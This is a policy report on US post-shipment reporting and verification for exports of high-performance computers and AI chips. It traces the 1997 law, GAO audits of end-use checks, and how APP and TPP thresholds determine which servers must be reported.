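# Post-shipment verification and reporting for exports of advanced computers, and whether they detect diversion

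## How exports of advanced computers are controlled and what diversion means

The United States controls exports of powerful computers and artificial intelligence (AI) chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Most of the work happens before shipment, when the seller determines whether the item needs permission and BIS grants or refuses it. After shipping certain computers to certain countries, the exporter must report the shipment to BIS and keep the records. US officials may also visit the buyer to check whether the machine is where it should be.

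Post-shipment duties matter because some machines do not stay at the location given in their export paperwork. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the diversion of AI chips to unauthorized countries, including China, as indisputable but describes the volume as unknown.

### From maker to data center

Suppose a company in California sells a server with eight AI chips to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor has a customer in Malaysia, a firm that runs a data center and rents out computing time.

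The California company is the exporter. BIS's *Part 772*, the chapter of definitions in the EAR, gives that name to the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of the item abroad. (Had a contractor built the server in Taiwan and shipped it straight to Singapore, the EAR might still apply, since they reach some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.)

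The exporter first has to classify the server. Every item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). High-performance computers fall under 4A003, where the 4 means computers and the A means equipment, as opposed to software or technology. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. BIS rates computers under 4A003 by Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which measures speed at 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind common in scientific simulation. For 4A090 it uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which also counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, and a single server can score highly on both measures.

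The ECCN, the destination, the buyer and the intended use determine whether a sale needs a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Some sales don't need one. Others qualify for a license exception, which BIS's *Part 740* describes as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a license. An exporter can use many exceptions without BIS reviewing the deal first, and by using one it certifies that it has met the conditions. BIS can still withdraw an exception without notice, and it can order a shipment already on its way to be returned or unloaded at any port of call.

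Several parties abroad then handle the server. The distributor in Singapore is the purchaser. A freight company there that takes possession only to pass the server on is an intermediate consignee. The Malaysian firm is the ultimate consignee, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines as the principal party abroad "who receives the exported or reexported items". It is probably also the end user, though the definition fits imperfectly, because an end user both receives the item and ultimately uses it. A customer who rents computing time over the internet uses the server without receiving it, so the term fits the data center better than the customer.

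US controls still apply after the server reaches Malaysia. If the firm sends it on to Thailand, that is a reexport. If the firm sells it to another buyer in the same city or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Either step may need its own authorization. The same rule applies to the distributor, so if it had bought the server for stock, with no customer in view, the later shipment from Singapore to Malaysia would also be a reexport. Under License Exception APP, the exception for computers, the exporter must put a notice on the commercial documents telling the buyer that these restrictions apply.

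No one in the chain can avoid liability by not asking questions. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS infers that awareness when someone consciously disregards or willfully avoids the facts.

### The lists of destinations

Whether the server needs a license, and whether anybody has to report it afterwards, depends on lists of countries that overlap badly.

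One set, the Computer Tiers, belongs to License Exception APP. As of December 2025, Computer Tier 3 had fifty destinations, including China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and no computer could go to any of them under that exception. Computer Tier 1 covers most of the rest of the world, and the present text has no Tier 2. The exporter's report after shipment applies only to Tier 3, according to *§ 743.2 High performance computers* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rule.

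The Country Groups are a separate set, used in many parts of the EAR. Group D lists destinations of concern by reason: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The AI chip rules use these groups to restrict exports by company headquarters as well as by destination. In May guidance, BIS (2026) said that exporters need a license for AI chips meant for any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in D:5 or Macau. They therefore need one to ship these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

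Citing the risk of diversion, BIS now requires a license for AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, the five countries it named in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, law firm alert, 2026). The requirement excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

| Destination | Computer Tier | Do AI chips need a license because of the destination? |
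|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | Yes, through Country Group D:5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | Yes, through Country Group D:4 |
| India | 3 | No |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | 1 | Yes, by name since November 2026 |
| Venezuela | 1 | Yes, through Country Group D:5 |
| Germany | 1 | No |

BIS singled out the five countries in the fourth row of the table as places from which AI chips are diverted, yet all five are in Computer Tier 1, so the § 743.2 report does not cover a server sent to any of them. The California company would not have to file this report for its sale to Malaysia. It could have to file one for a fast enough computer sent to India, even though that destination alone does not trigger a license requirement for AI chips.

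The Computer Tiers are separate from the tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), though the two are easily confused. The rule would have sorted all countries into three tiers for AI chip licensing, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026. A country's place can differ between the two systems. Singapore, for example, is in Computer Tier 1 but was outside the Diffusion Rule's most favored group. In a 2025 news article, "Tier 3 country" probably refers to the Diffusion Rule.

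### What counts as diversion

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that its export authorization did not allow. A server could be diverted in three main ways, which leave very different evidence.

The buyer may be a front from the start. In this case, the Malaysian firm is a shell company with a rented office, set up by people who always intended the server for China. Every document names the shell, so the exporter's records can be complete and consistent but still wrong about who the server is for. The best chance of catching this is early, by asking whether the firm has a building, a power supply and any business that needs eight AI chips.

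In other cases, a real buyer receives the server as declared, but the server later leaves the site. For example, the buyer might run it for six months, then sell it to a broker who ships it across a border. The first export was lawful and the paperwork was true when the exporter filled it in, so the breach is the later reexport or transfer. An inspector would find nothing wrong in the first month, but by the seventh would find an empty rack or perhaps a different server.

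The third way is to use the hardware remotely. The server stays in the correct building in Malaysia while a forbidden party uses it over the internet. An inspector who checked the machine's location and serial number would find nothing wrong. The evidence is in customer contracts, payment records and logs of who used the chips. Unauthorized parties can also get remote access to chips that are lawfully in China. When BIS set conditions in January 2026 for licensing certain chips to China, one condition published in the Federal Register was that the recipient screen its customers to prevent such access.

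Whether remote use legally counts as diversion depends on what the authorization and the rules forbade at the time. When BIS (2026) announced its November rule, it said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule requires a license where the exporter knows that the chips will provide significant computing power to companies from D:5 or Macau, and it also covers a later switch to such customers. The law before November is less clear. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". Estimates of how much diversion has taken place could therefore differ widely, depending on whether they count rented computing time or only missing hardware.

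### Three activities that share the name verification

Under § 743.2, "Post shipment verification reporting", the exporter sends BIS a written statement of what it shipped and to whom, due by the end of the month after the export, and certifies that the contents are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Nobody inspects the computers as part of this reporting. If a false buyer has deceived the exporter, the exporter can certify false information in good faith. BIS analysts could still use the report to notice an address that has received far more machines than it could house, or to match a serial number to a machine that turns up elsewhere. But § 743.2 doesn't require the exporter to update the report if the server moves.

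Some sellers follow up with their customers by choice, and some license exceptions require a form of follow-up. A company that uses License Exception RFF to sell chipmaking equipment to certain restricted factories must report each installation within 30 days. Every February, it must also report that it has confirmed the factory is not using the equipment to make advanced chips. Under License Exception ACM, which covers the making and storage of AI chips on their way to customers, the companies involved must count the controlled items that enter and leave each facility and update the count at least every six months. Unlike the exporter's report, such follow-up can reveal that an item was later moved or put to a different use. A seller that services a machine may also be the first to notice that it no longer shows signs of use. But sellers have a motive not to check closely, because they may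 lose the customer, and they have no power to enter a building if the customer refuses.

Only the end-use check is carried out by the government. An official, often an export control officer whom BIS has posted abroad, checks that the buyer is genuine and uses the item as authorized. The check can take place before BIS decides on a license or after delivery. Officials call a check after delivery a post-shipment verification, the same phrase the EAR use for the exporter's paperwork. The official can see the building, read the serial number and ask questions, so a check can expose a shell company or a missing server, but it cannot easily show who is logged in. The check also depends on access, which BIS secures in advance for some goods. Under License Exception STA, most buyers of certain military and spacecraft items must agree in writing, before shipment, to permit a US government end-use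 check.

In what follows, "post-shipment report" means the exporter's filing and "post-shipment verification" means the visit.

### What the duties are for

Post-shipment duties are meant to detect diversion, deter it, create records for investigators, and inform BIS's licensing decisions and Congress's oversight. A duty can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so each purpose needs its own test.

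How well a verification or reporting duty detects diversion depends on the share of diverted machines it reveals. Neither the number of visits nor the number of violations found measures this share, because neither shows how many machines were diverted in total. Finding ten missing servers is a good result if twelve are missing, but a poor one if ten thousand are. Nobody can calculate the share directly while the total is unknown.

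Deterrence is even harder to measure, because it consists of diversions that did not happen. It might show up indirectly as higher prices for smuggled chips or longer smuggling routes. CSET counts imposing costs on smugglers as a benefit of tracking chips, separate from generating leads. Detection and deterrence can also push the number of diversions found in opposite directions, because a requirement that deters smugglers leaves fewer to find. A year with few findings could therefore mean either that smugglers gave up or that inspectors missed them.

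Export records can help investigators even if they never alert anyone to diversion. Suppose an informant photographs a server in Shenzhen. If the exporter's records link its serial number to a named buyer and a date, investigators have somewhere to start and may be able to show what the seller knew. How useful the records are for this purpose depends on how complete they are and how quickly investigators can obtain them.

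Congress needs figures that are complete and comparable from year to year, and a reporting duty could supply them even if it detected no diversion. For licensing, a result is useful if it changes a later decision, which it can do without proof of diversion. If BIS cannot confirm through an end-use check that a foreign party is genuine, it can put that party on its public Unverified List, and exporters may then no longer use a license exception for any transaction involving that party.

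## Why Congress required checks after shipment, and what the first checks found

In November 1997, Congress began requiring post-delivery checks on exported high-performance computers. Less than two years earlier, the Clinton administration had stopped licensing most of these exports and left sellers to decide which foreign buyers were safe. Congress acted after US computers were found in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and at a Chinese military institute.

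The administration's rules of January 1996 introduced the Computer Tiers, originally four groups of countries, and rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A desktop PC of 1998 scored about 400. Tier 3 had fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a license to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in these countries, but could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers without one. The exporter judged which kind of buyer it had. The number of licenses issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by GAO, Congress's audit agency (then the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office). Some officials in government and industry thought that sellers lacked the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones, particularly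 in China.

The looser rules rested largely on a 1995 Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. GAO found no empirical evidence behind that conclusion. Its own market review suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions.

### The sales that prompted the law

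The Russian computers went to Arzamas-16, now Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), states that Washington had refused several requests to export computers to Russia for nuclear work, and that Russia then reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the license requirement. GAO puts the number at 17, which better fits the 17 counts of violating export law to which an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998. The subsidiary received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of talks Russia agreed instead to move them to a commercial computing center in the same town.

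The Chinese case involved a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research facility of the People's Liberation Army. One of Sun's Hong Kong distributors allegedly sold it to the institute in 1997 without a license, and it went back to the United States that November. These details come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, who present them tentatively. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) confirms an unlicensed export to a Chinese military user in 1997 but names neither the institute nor the manufacturer. McLoughlin and Fergusson credit an executive branch review with exposing the case. A post-shipment visit could not have done so because China did not allow such visits at the time.

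### What the 1998 Act requires

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. The act predates the Cox Committee, which the House created in 1998 to investigate the transfer of US technology to China, although McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the act as partly an answer to that committee. Sections 1211 to 1215 deal with computers, and the legal publisher Counsel Stack reproduces them as later amended.

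Section 1211 took some of the decision away from the seller. Anyone planning to export or reexport a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 must first notify the Commerce Secretary, who has 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (since merged into State). If Commerce or any of these agencies objects in writing within ten days, the exporter needs a license. Otherwise the sale can go ahead without one.

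The President may raise the 2,000 figure, but must first report to Congress on whether comparable machines are available from other countries, what military uses they could serve and how those uses would affect US security. The President may also take countries off the list, but Congress barred the removal of nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, including China and Russia.

Section 1212 called for a single report listing every export above 2,000 MTOPS since the new rules of January 1996.

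Under section 1213, the Commerce Secretary "shall conduct post-shipment verification of each digital computer" above the threshold that is exported from the United States to Tier 3. The word "each" rules out sampling. Every year the Secretary must send Congress a list of these exports, with the destination, date, intended user, intended use and result of the check, and must explain in detail why any check did not take place. However, Congress set no deadline for the checks, and the only consequence of missing one was having to explain why. Section 1213 also leaves out reexports, which section 1211 covers. If a distributor in Singapore bought a computer for stock and later resold it to India, the resale would require advance notice but, under the Act's wording, no post-shipment check.

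Section 1214 required GAO to study the risks of selling computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and required Commerce to give exporters a way to ask about questionable buyers. Section 1215 names the four congressional committees that receive the reports.

### How a government visit became an exporter's report

BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, put the Act into effect in February 1998. Section 1213 places the duty on the Commerce Secretary and doesn't mention exporters. But the Bureau's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) turned this into a requirement that each exporter file a written report within 30 days of export. The exporter had to give the notice or license number, the date, the end user and a contact person there, the carrier, the waybill number and a description of the goods, and certify the contents. The Bureau estimated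 that a report would take 15 minutes. It put the reporting duty in the EAR under the heading "Post-shipment verification", which is also the name for the inspections.

The form told the government which machine to look for on a visit, and where. The first version let exporters identify computers by model number alone, so an inspector could not tell from the form whether the machine on site was the one that had been shipped. In November 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers; Post-shipment Verification Reporting Procedures* (1998) also required the serial number and the MTOPS rating. The same rule moved the deadline to the end of the month after export, which is still the deadline in the eCFR text of § 743.2. It also sent the reports to a new High Performance Computer Team, which the Bureau had set up to handle the volume of verifications.

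Exporters' records could also name the wrong end user. GAO had found resellers listed as end users in records kept under the 1996 rules. One company reported a single intermediary, although its staff said it used several. Another listed the end use of several computers as "resale". A third did better because its contracts required resellers to identify the final customer.

### The first year of checks

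Between November 18, 1997, and November 17, 1998, US companies exported 390 computers that section 1213 required Commerce to check. GAO took the results from Commerce's annual report to Congress.

| Destination | Exported | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
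| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Thirteen other countries | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

Commerce had checked 27 percent of the computers overall, and just over half of those outside China. Of the 96 unchecked computers outside China, 87 were waiting for a visit that Commerce had requested or planned.

Commerce sent out teams, usually of two agents, for two or three weeks at a time, and also used commercial officers at US embassies. During fiscal year 1998, the teams went twice to Russia and once each to Israel, Egypt and India. Under their guidelines, they were to record the serial number, find out whether anyone had upgraded the machine, and judge whether its use matched the stated purpose. They were also to look for signs of military ownership and for security that seemed too strict for a commercial site, and to find out who had remote access and for what purpose.

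Commerce rated all 104 completed checks favorable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception. That count excluded a check that was still open, which had found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of the EAR. Visits covering roughly 106 machines therefore found two suspected diversions, which is evidence that a visit can detect a resale. But nobody can apply that rate to the unvisited machines, because officials had made almost no visits in the country that worried Congress most.

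China accounted for two-thirds of the unchecked computers, for two main reasons. Companies had shipped 105 of them before June 1998, when Commerce and China's trade ministry reached an arrangement on visits, and China refused checks on anything that had arrived earlier. Companies shipped another 82 after the arrangement but without the Chinese end-user certificate it required, largely because the Bureau did not make exporters obtain one for these sales until February 1999.

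China conceded little in the arrangement. *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to a Senate committee (Johnson, 2000), set out the terms. China treated US requests as non-binding, one of its own ministries would do the checking, and American officials could attend only by invitation. China would also permit no check more than six months after a computer arrived, so an inspection could not catch a buyer who waited until the seventh month to pass the machine on. Some of those six months could pass before the exporter had to report the shipment, since a company that shipped on March 1 had until April 30 to do so.

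Commerce told GAO that it was futile to seek visits to the 187 computers outside the arrangement. It also complained that the mandatory checks took agents away from investigations, and predicted that checking every machine would soon be impossible as computers became faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the law required the visits anyway, and that Commerce could not name any other check it had dropped for lack of staff or show when the task would become impossible. Commerce's prediction was still fairly accurate. By January 2002, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, about 700 inspections were backlogged, some for computers so old that they no longer needed control. The official who gave that figure also testified that China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

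Agencies blocked more sales through the advance notices than they called into question through the visits. Between February 1998 and March 1999, they reviewed 938 notices and objected to 101. Of the resulting license applications, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those 79 exports as well. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received computers without a license. GAO took the nine as proof that the notices worked, while Commerce pointed out that they amounted to only 2.61 percent of earlier unlicensed exports. The blocked sales were not proven diversions, and some exporters substituted a machine below 2,000 MTOPS. Still, agencies could act on suspicion before shipment, without the evidence that agents had to find on a visit.

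### What a visit could establish

GAO criticized the checks' coverage, the officers' skills and the method itself. For computers, the criticism of skills was the weakest of the three.

GAO's objection to the method dates from 1998. GAO accepted that visits were useful against physical diversion because they showed that a computer was in the right place, but they did not show what it was being used for. Staff at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories said that a user could easily hide this. An expert could find out by examining the machine's internal data, but that would be expensive and more intrusive than most buyers would welcome. GAO therefore limited its criticism to visits "as traditionally conducted". Some licenses already provided for further checks, including reviews of computer logs, short-notice inspections and remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials said that they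 no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded such safeguards as ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) covered all kinds of licensed goods. The auditors read the reports of 428 checks in countries of concern from fiscal years 2000 to 2002, surveyed the agents who had traveled to make such checks (26 of 35 replied), spoke to 25 companies abroad and watched one team at work in Russia. The 428 checks equaled about 6 percent of the 7,680 licenses for those countries. That figure slightly overstates the share of licenses checked, because some of the checks were on goods that needed no license.

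Agents had rated 82 percent of the 428 checks favorable, but in 62 of those favorable cases no agent had seen the item. In 104 checks, agents visited the importer instead of the company using the goods, and they rated 57 of these favorable. One team in Russia asked about thermal cameras when all but one were in the field, took the company's word and recorded a favorable result.

Over three-quarters of the agents had no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other fields that made up most of their checks. But about two-thirds said they found it easy to assess license conditions on digital computers, electrical equipment and machine tools. They had more trouble with chemicals, pathogens and software. An agent needs little expertise to confirm that a computer is there, since it has a serial number and tends to stay in one room, but needs much more to find out what it runs.

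Unfavorable results also had few consequences. Commerce recorded 81 worldwide over the three years and put 53 companies on an internal watch list, which exporters could not see. Officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check, although Commerce's database did not record where cases came from.

Julie Myers, Commerce's assistant secretary for export enforcement, replied that GAO had judged the checks against a goal they were never meant to meet. She wrote that a check was valid for "one point in time" and that its results helped officials decide later license applications. She cited a license that Commerce had refused after a check found the buyer diverting crime-control goods to China. GAO answered that Commerce's own guidance called the checks the first line of defense after export, and that Commerce officials had ranked them below other sources of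 information for licensing. Myers conceded that agents should not have rated the examples in GAO's draft as favorable, and said that a protocol introduced in June 2003 would class such checks differently. The protocol also required training before each trip, which two agents had received by December 2003.

### How rising thresholds shrank the duty

At first the President could raise the threshold for advance notices, but the threshold for required visits stayed at 2,000 MTOPS. In October 1999 Congress linked the two, so that every increase in the notice threshold also exempted more computers from inspection.

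| In force from | Level for verification (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 12,500 |
| By early 2001 | 28,000 |
| March 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

vLex, a legal database, carries the rule behind the March 2001 step. The last increase left the threshold 95 times higher than the original. Of the 220 computers that US companies sent to Tier 3 between January 1996 and September 1997, only one exceeded 13,000 MTOPS, so the August 2000 level would have exempted nearly all of them. The fall in actual coverage must have been gentler, because computers were getting faster too.

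There was good reason to raise the level, because by 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and keeping the original figure would have required Commerce to send agents to inspect office PCs. GAO agreed that computing power was spreading but said the administration had not shown at what speed control became unworkable. Johnson testified that officials had based the July 1999 increase on processors that manufacturers expected to sell, and had not assessed how military uses of such computers would affect US security. He listed the speeds that various military uses needed, including 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS for designing a strike aircraft and about 10,000 to 21,000 for simulating a nuclear blast. The most demanding use, a signal-processing task, needed about 120,000, so by 2002 every use on the list was below the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough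 analysis of that year's increase, and in June 2006 GAO again found that a President's justification did not fully meet the Act's requirements.

Exporters also had less paperwork to file. BIS stopped requiring advance notices in March 2001, when every computer above the notice level needed a license anyway. After the 2002 increase, exporters had to file post-shipment reports only for licensed computers above 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. BIS later replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance. An earlier version of § 743.2, reproduced on the law website Chan Robles, set the reporting threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops, and the current version refers to the figure in ECCN 4A003.

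### Whether the Act is still in force

President Clinton recommended in January 2001 that his successor seek repeal of the computer provisions, and members of both houses introduced bills to repeal them, but none became law. The provisions still appear in a recent edition of the US Code on Counsel Stack, as a note beneath part of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed that act in 2018, but the computer provisions belong to a separate law. In June 2017 the President delegated to the Commerce Secretary the task of justifying threshold changes to Congress. The Commerce Department is therefore responsible both for making the visits and for justifying changes that would reduce their number.

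It is harder to establish how fully Commerce carries out section 1213. Exporters still file their reports, and in a 2005 notice the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it needed the reports to meet the government's duty to verify each computer. It is unclear whether Congress still receives the yearly list of computers and results. The BIS *FY 2025 Annual Report* follows the list of topics in a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In 2004 a new agreement changed the terms for visits in China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined whether BIS had made its checks there and in Hong Kong on time.

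## Which shipments must be reported, and what the exporter must report and keep

Exporters still report computers under § 743.2 of the EAR, a section based on the 1998 rules. According to the eCFR's *High performance computers*, which reproduces the text in force on July 20, 2026, BIS last amended the section in September 2016. BIS began controlling AI chips only in October 2022, so it did not write the reporting requirement with them in mind.

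An exporter must report a shipment if the computer is going to a Computer Tier 3 destination and its APP is above the threshold in ECCN 4A003.b, which is 70 weighted teraflops (WT). Exporters may also have to report parts that upgrade a computer already in a Tier 3 country.

BIS may have changed the wording of § 743.2 since July. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, amends part 743, which contains that section, and part 762, on records. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention Computer Tier 3 or high-performance computers, but it does mention new reporting on AI chips that go to American-owned companies in the five countries BIS named for their diversion risk. Morrison Foerster adds that this duty applies to companies that reexport or transfer the chips as well as to exporters. The new duty would explain the amendment to part 743, and probably the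 one to part 762, which lists the provisions that create records. A change to § 743.2 therefore looks unlikely, though the summary doesn't rule it out.

### Where the computer is going

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* lists the Tier 3 destinations in § 740.7(d). The fifty entries include China, Macau, Russia, India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Israel, Egypt, the Gulf monarchies, Kazakhstan and most of the other former Soviet republics. Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export rules. Iran and North Korea are not on the list, because much broader embargoes cover them.

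Section 743.2 requires reports only for exports, in the EAR's narrow sense of shipments that leave the United States. If the California company's distributor in Singapore resells a server from stock to a firm in Mumbai, no one has to report that reexport under the section. The section also does not cover a server that a contract manufacturer builds in Taiwan and ships straight to India. This is a large gap, because contract manufacturers assemble many AI servers outside the United States. Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had online in October 2004 described the reporting requirement more broadly, applying it to "exports or reexports" under license.

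### How BIS measures the computer

APP replaced the old MTOPS rating in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) carried out a decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The formula adds up the processors in a computer:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

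R is the highest rate at which a processor could perform 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications, in trillions per second (teraflops). The exporter calculates it by multiplying the number of these operations per clock cycle by the clock frequency. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an R of zero, even if it is fast at other work. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which are built to work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others.

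The exporter counts processors as one computer if they share memory or work together through specially designed hardware, as the eight chips in an AI server do. Machines that communicate only over a local network count separately. Under this formula, a data center with a thousand ordinary servers counts as a thousand computers, even if its operator runs them together on one task.

The 70 WT threshold took effect in March 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security implemented Wassenaar decisions from December 2021. It is 93 times the 0.75 WT threshold that applied in 2006. Section 740.7 also contains a separate figure of 140 WT, which limits the know-how about using computers that a company may share, under License Exception APP, with foreign nationals from Tier 3 destinations.

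The AI chip controls use TPP instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) wrote the present test into ECCN 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations that a chip could perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, the basic step in running a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so an exporter can multiply the teraflops on a datasheet by the bit length (the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied). If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

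TPP uses a chip's speed without sparsity, a technique that lets many AI chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Makers often advertise the speed with sparsity in their datasheets, which is typically twice as high and would overstate TPP.

A chip reaches the main threshold, in 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800, which equals 600 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion with 16-bit numbers. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density (roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more. BIS applies these thresholds to each chip and does not add together the performance of the chips in a server. A server falls under 4A090.a if any chip in it meets either threshold.

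### Two eight-chip servers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some AI chips eligible in January for case-by-case licensing to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) names Nvidia's H200 as one of them, so a server with eight H200s is a realistic example of a licensed sale to a Tier 3 destination.

Nvidia's datasheet gives the H200 a top speed of 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic. Multiplying that by a weight of 0.3 gives 20.1 WT per chip, or 160.8 WT for eight chips, more than twice the reporting threshold. For 8-bit arithmetic, the datasheet gives 3,958 teraflops with sparsity, or 1,979 without. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives each chip a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the AI chip threshold.

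Nvidia's newer B300 has very little 64-bit capacity. Nvidia rates a board with eight B300s at a total of 10 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 3 WT. In 4-bit arithmetic, the same board reaches 108,000 teraflops without sparsity, or 13,500 per chip. Multiplying 13,500 by 4 gives a TPP of 54,000.

| | Eight H200 chips | Eight B300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed of all eight (teraflops) | 536 | 10 |
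| APP with a weight of 0.3 (WT) | 160.8 | 3 |
| APP with a weight of 0.9 (WT) | 482.4 | 9 |
| TPP of each chip | 15,832 | 54,000 |
| Above the AI chip threshold of 4,800? | Yes | Yes |
| Above the reporting threshold of 70 WT? | Yes | No |

A server can therefore be far above the AI chip threshold and still not have to be reported. The B300 has more than three times the TPP of the H200, but a B300 server has less than 2 percent of the APP of an H200 server. The ordinary processors alongside the AI chips would add a few weighted teraflops to each server, too little to change either result.

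This change happened within one generation of products. Nvidia rates a board with eight B200s, the model just before the B300, at about 300 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic. That comes to roughly 90 WT, so an exporter would have to report it. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, reaches about 1 teraflop in 64-bit arithmetic. A server with eight H20s scores 2.4 WT, so an exporter would not have to report it, even though BIS has required a license to send that chip to China since April 2025.

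Larger machines do not necessarily have to be reported. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 AI chips from the same family as the B300, joined by special hardware to work as one computer. Together, the AI chips have 100 teraflops of 64-bit speed, or 30 WT. The rack's 36 general-purpose processors, at about 3.5 teraflops each, add roughly 38 WT, for a total of about 68 WT. This is so close to the threshold that a slightly different clock speed could determine whether the exporter has to report the machine.

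The November 2026 rule does add up TPP across machines, but to determine whether a license is required. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, gives companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Exceeding that amount would take 758 H200s, or about 95 of the servers in the example.

### Doubts about the calculation

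The choice of weight is somewhat debatable. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers, each holding 64 or more numbers. Nvidia's chips process work in groups of 32, which suggests the lower weight of 0.3. AMD's data center chips use groups of 64, so the weight of 0.9 is easier to justify for them. The choice doesn't affect the two eight-chip servers, but the 72-chip rack would reach 90 WT from its AI chips alone if they counted as vector processors.

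An exporter also has to choose the right speed from the datasheet. Nvidia lists two 64-bit figures for the H200: 34 teraflops for its general arithmetic units and 67 for its tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers. The formula uses the theoretical maximum, so 67 looks correct. An eight-chip server must be reported with either figure, since even the lower one gives 81.6 WT. A four-chip server comes to 40.8 WT with the lower figure and 80.4 WT with the higher, so the exporter would report it only if it used the higher figure. Software can also build 64-bit results from lower-precision operations, which the formula does not expressly address.

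A server's classification can also lead an exporter to overlook a required report. Exporters may classify a server by its encryption features instead of its speed, under codes such as 5A992.z, where the z marks goods that meet the AI chip limits but belong under another heading. As worded, § 743.2 requires a report when the APP exceeds the number given in 4A003.b, whatever the server's own code, so an H200 server classified as 5A992.z should still need one. An exporter that checks for the duty only when it classifies something under 4A003 could easily miss it.

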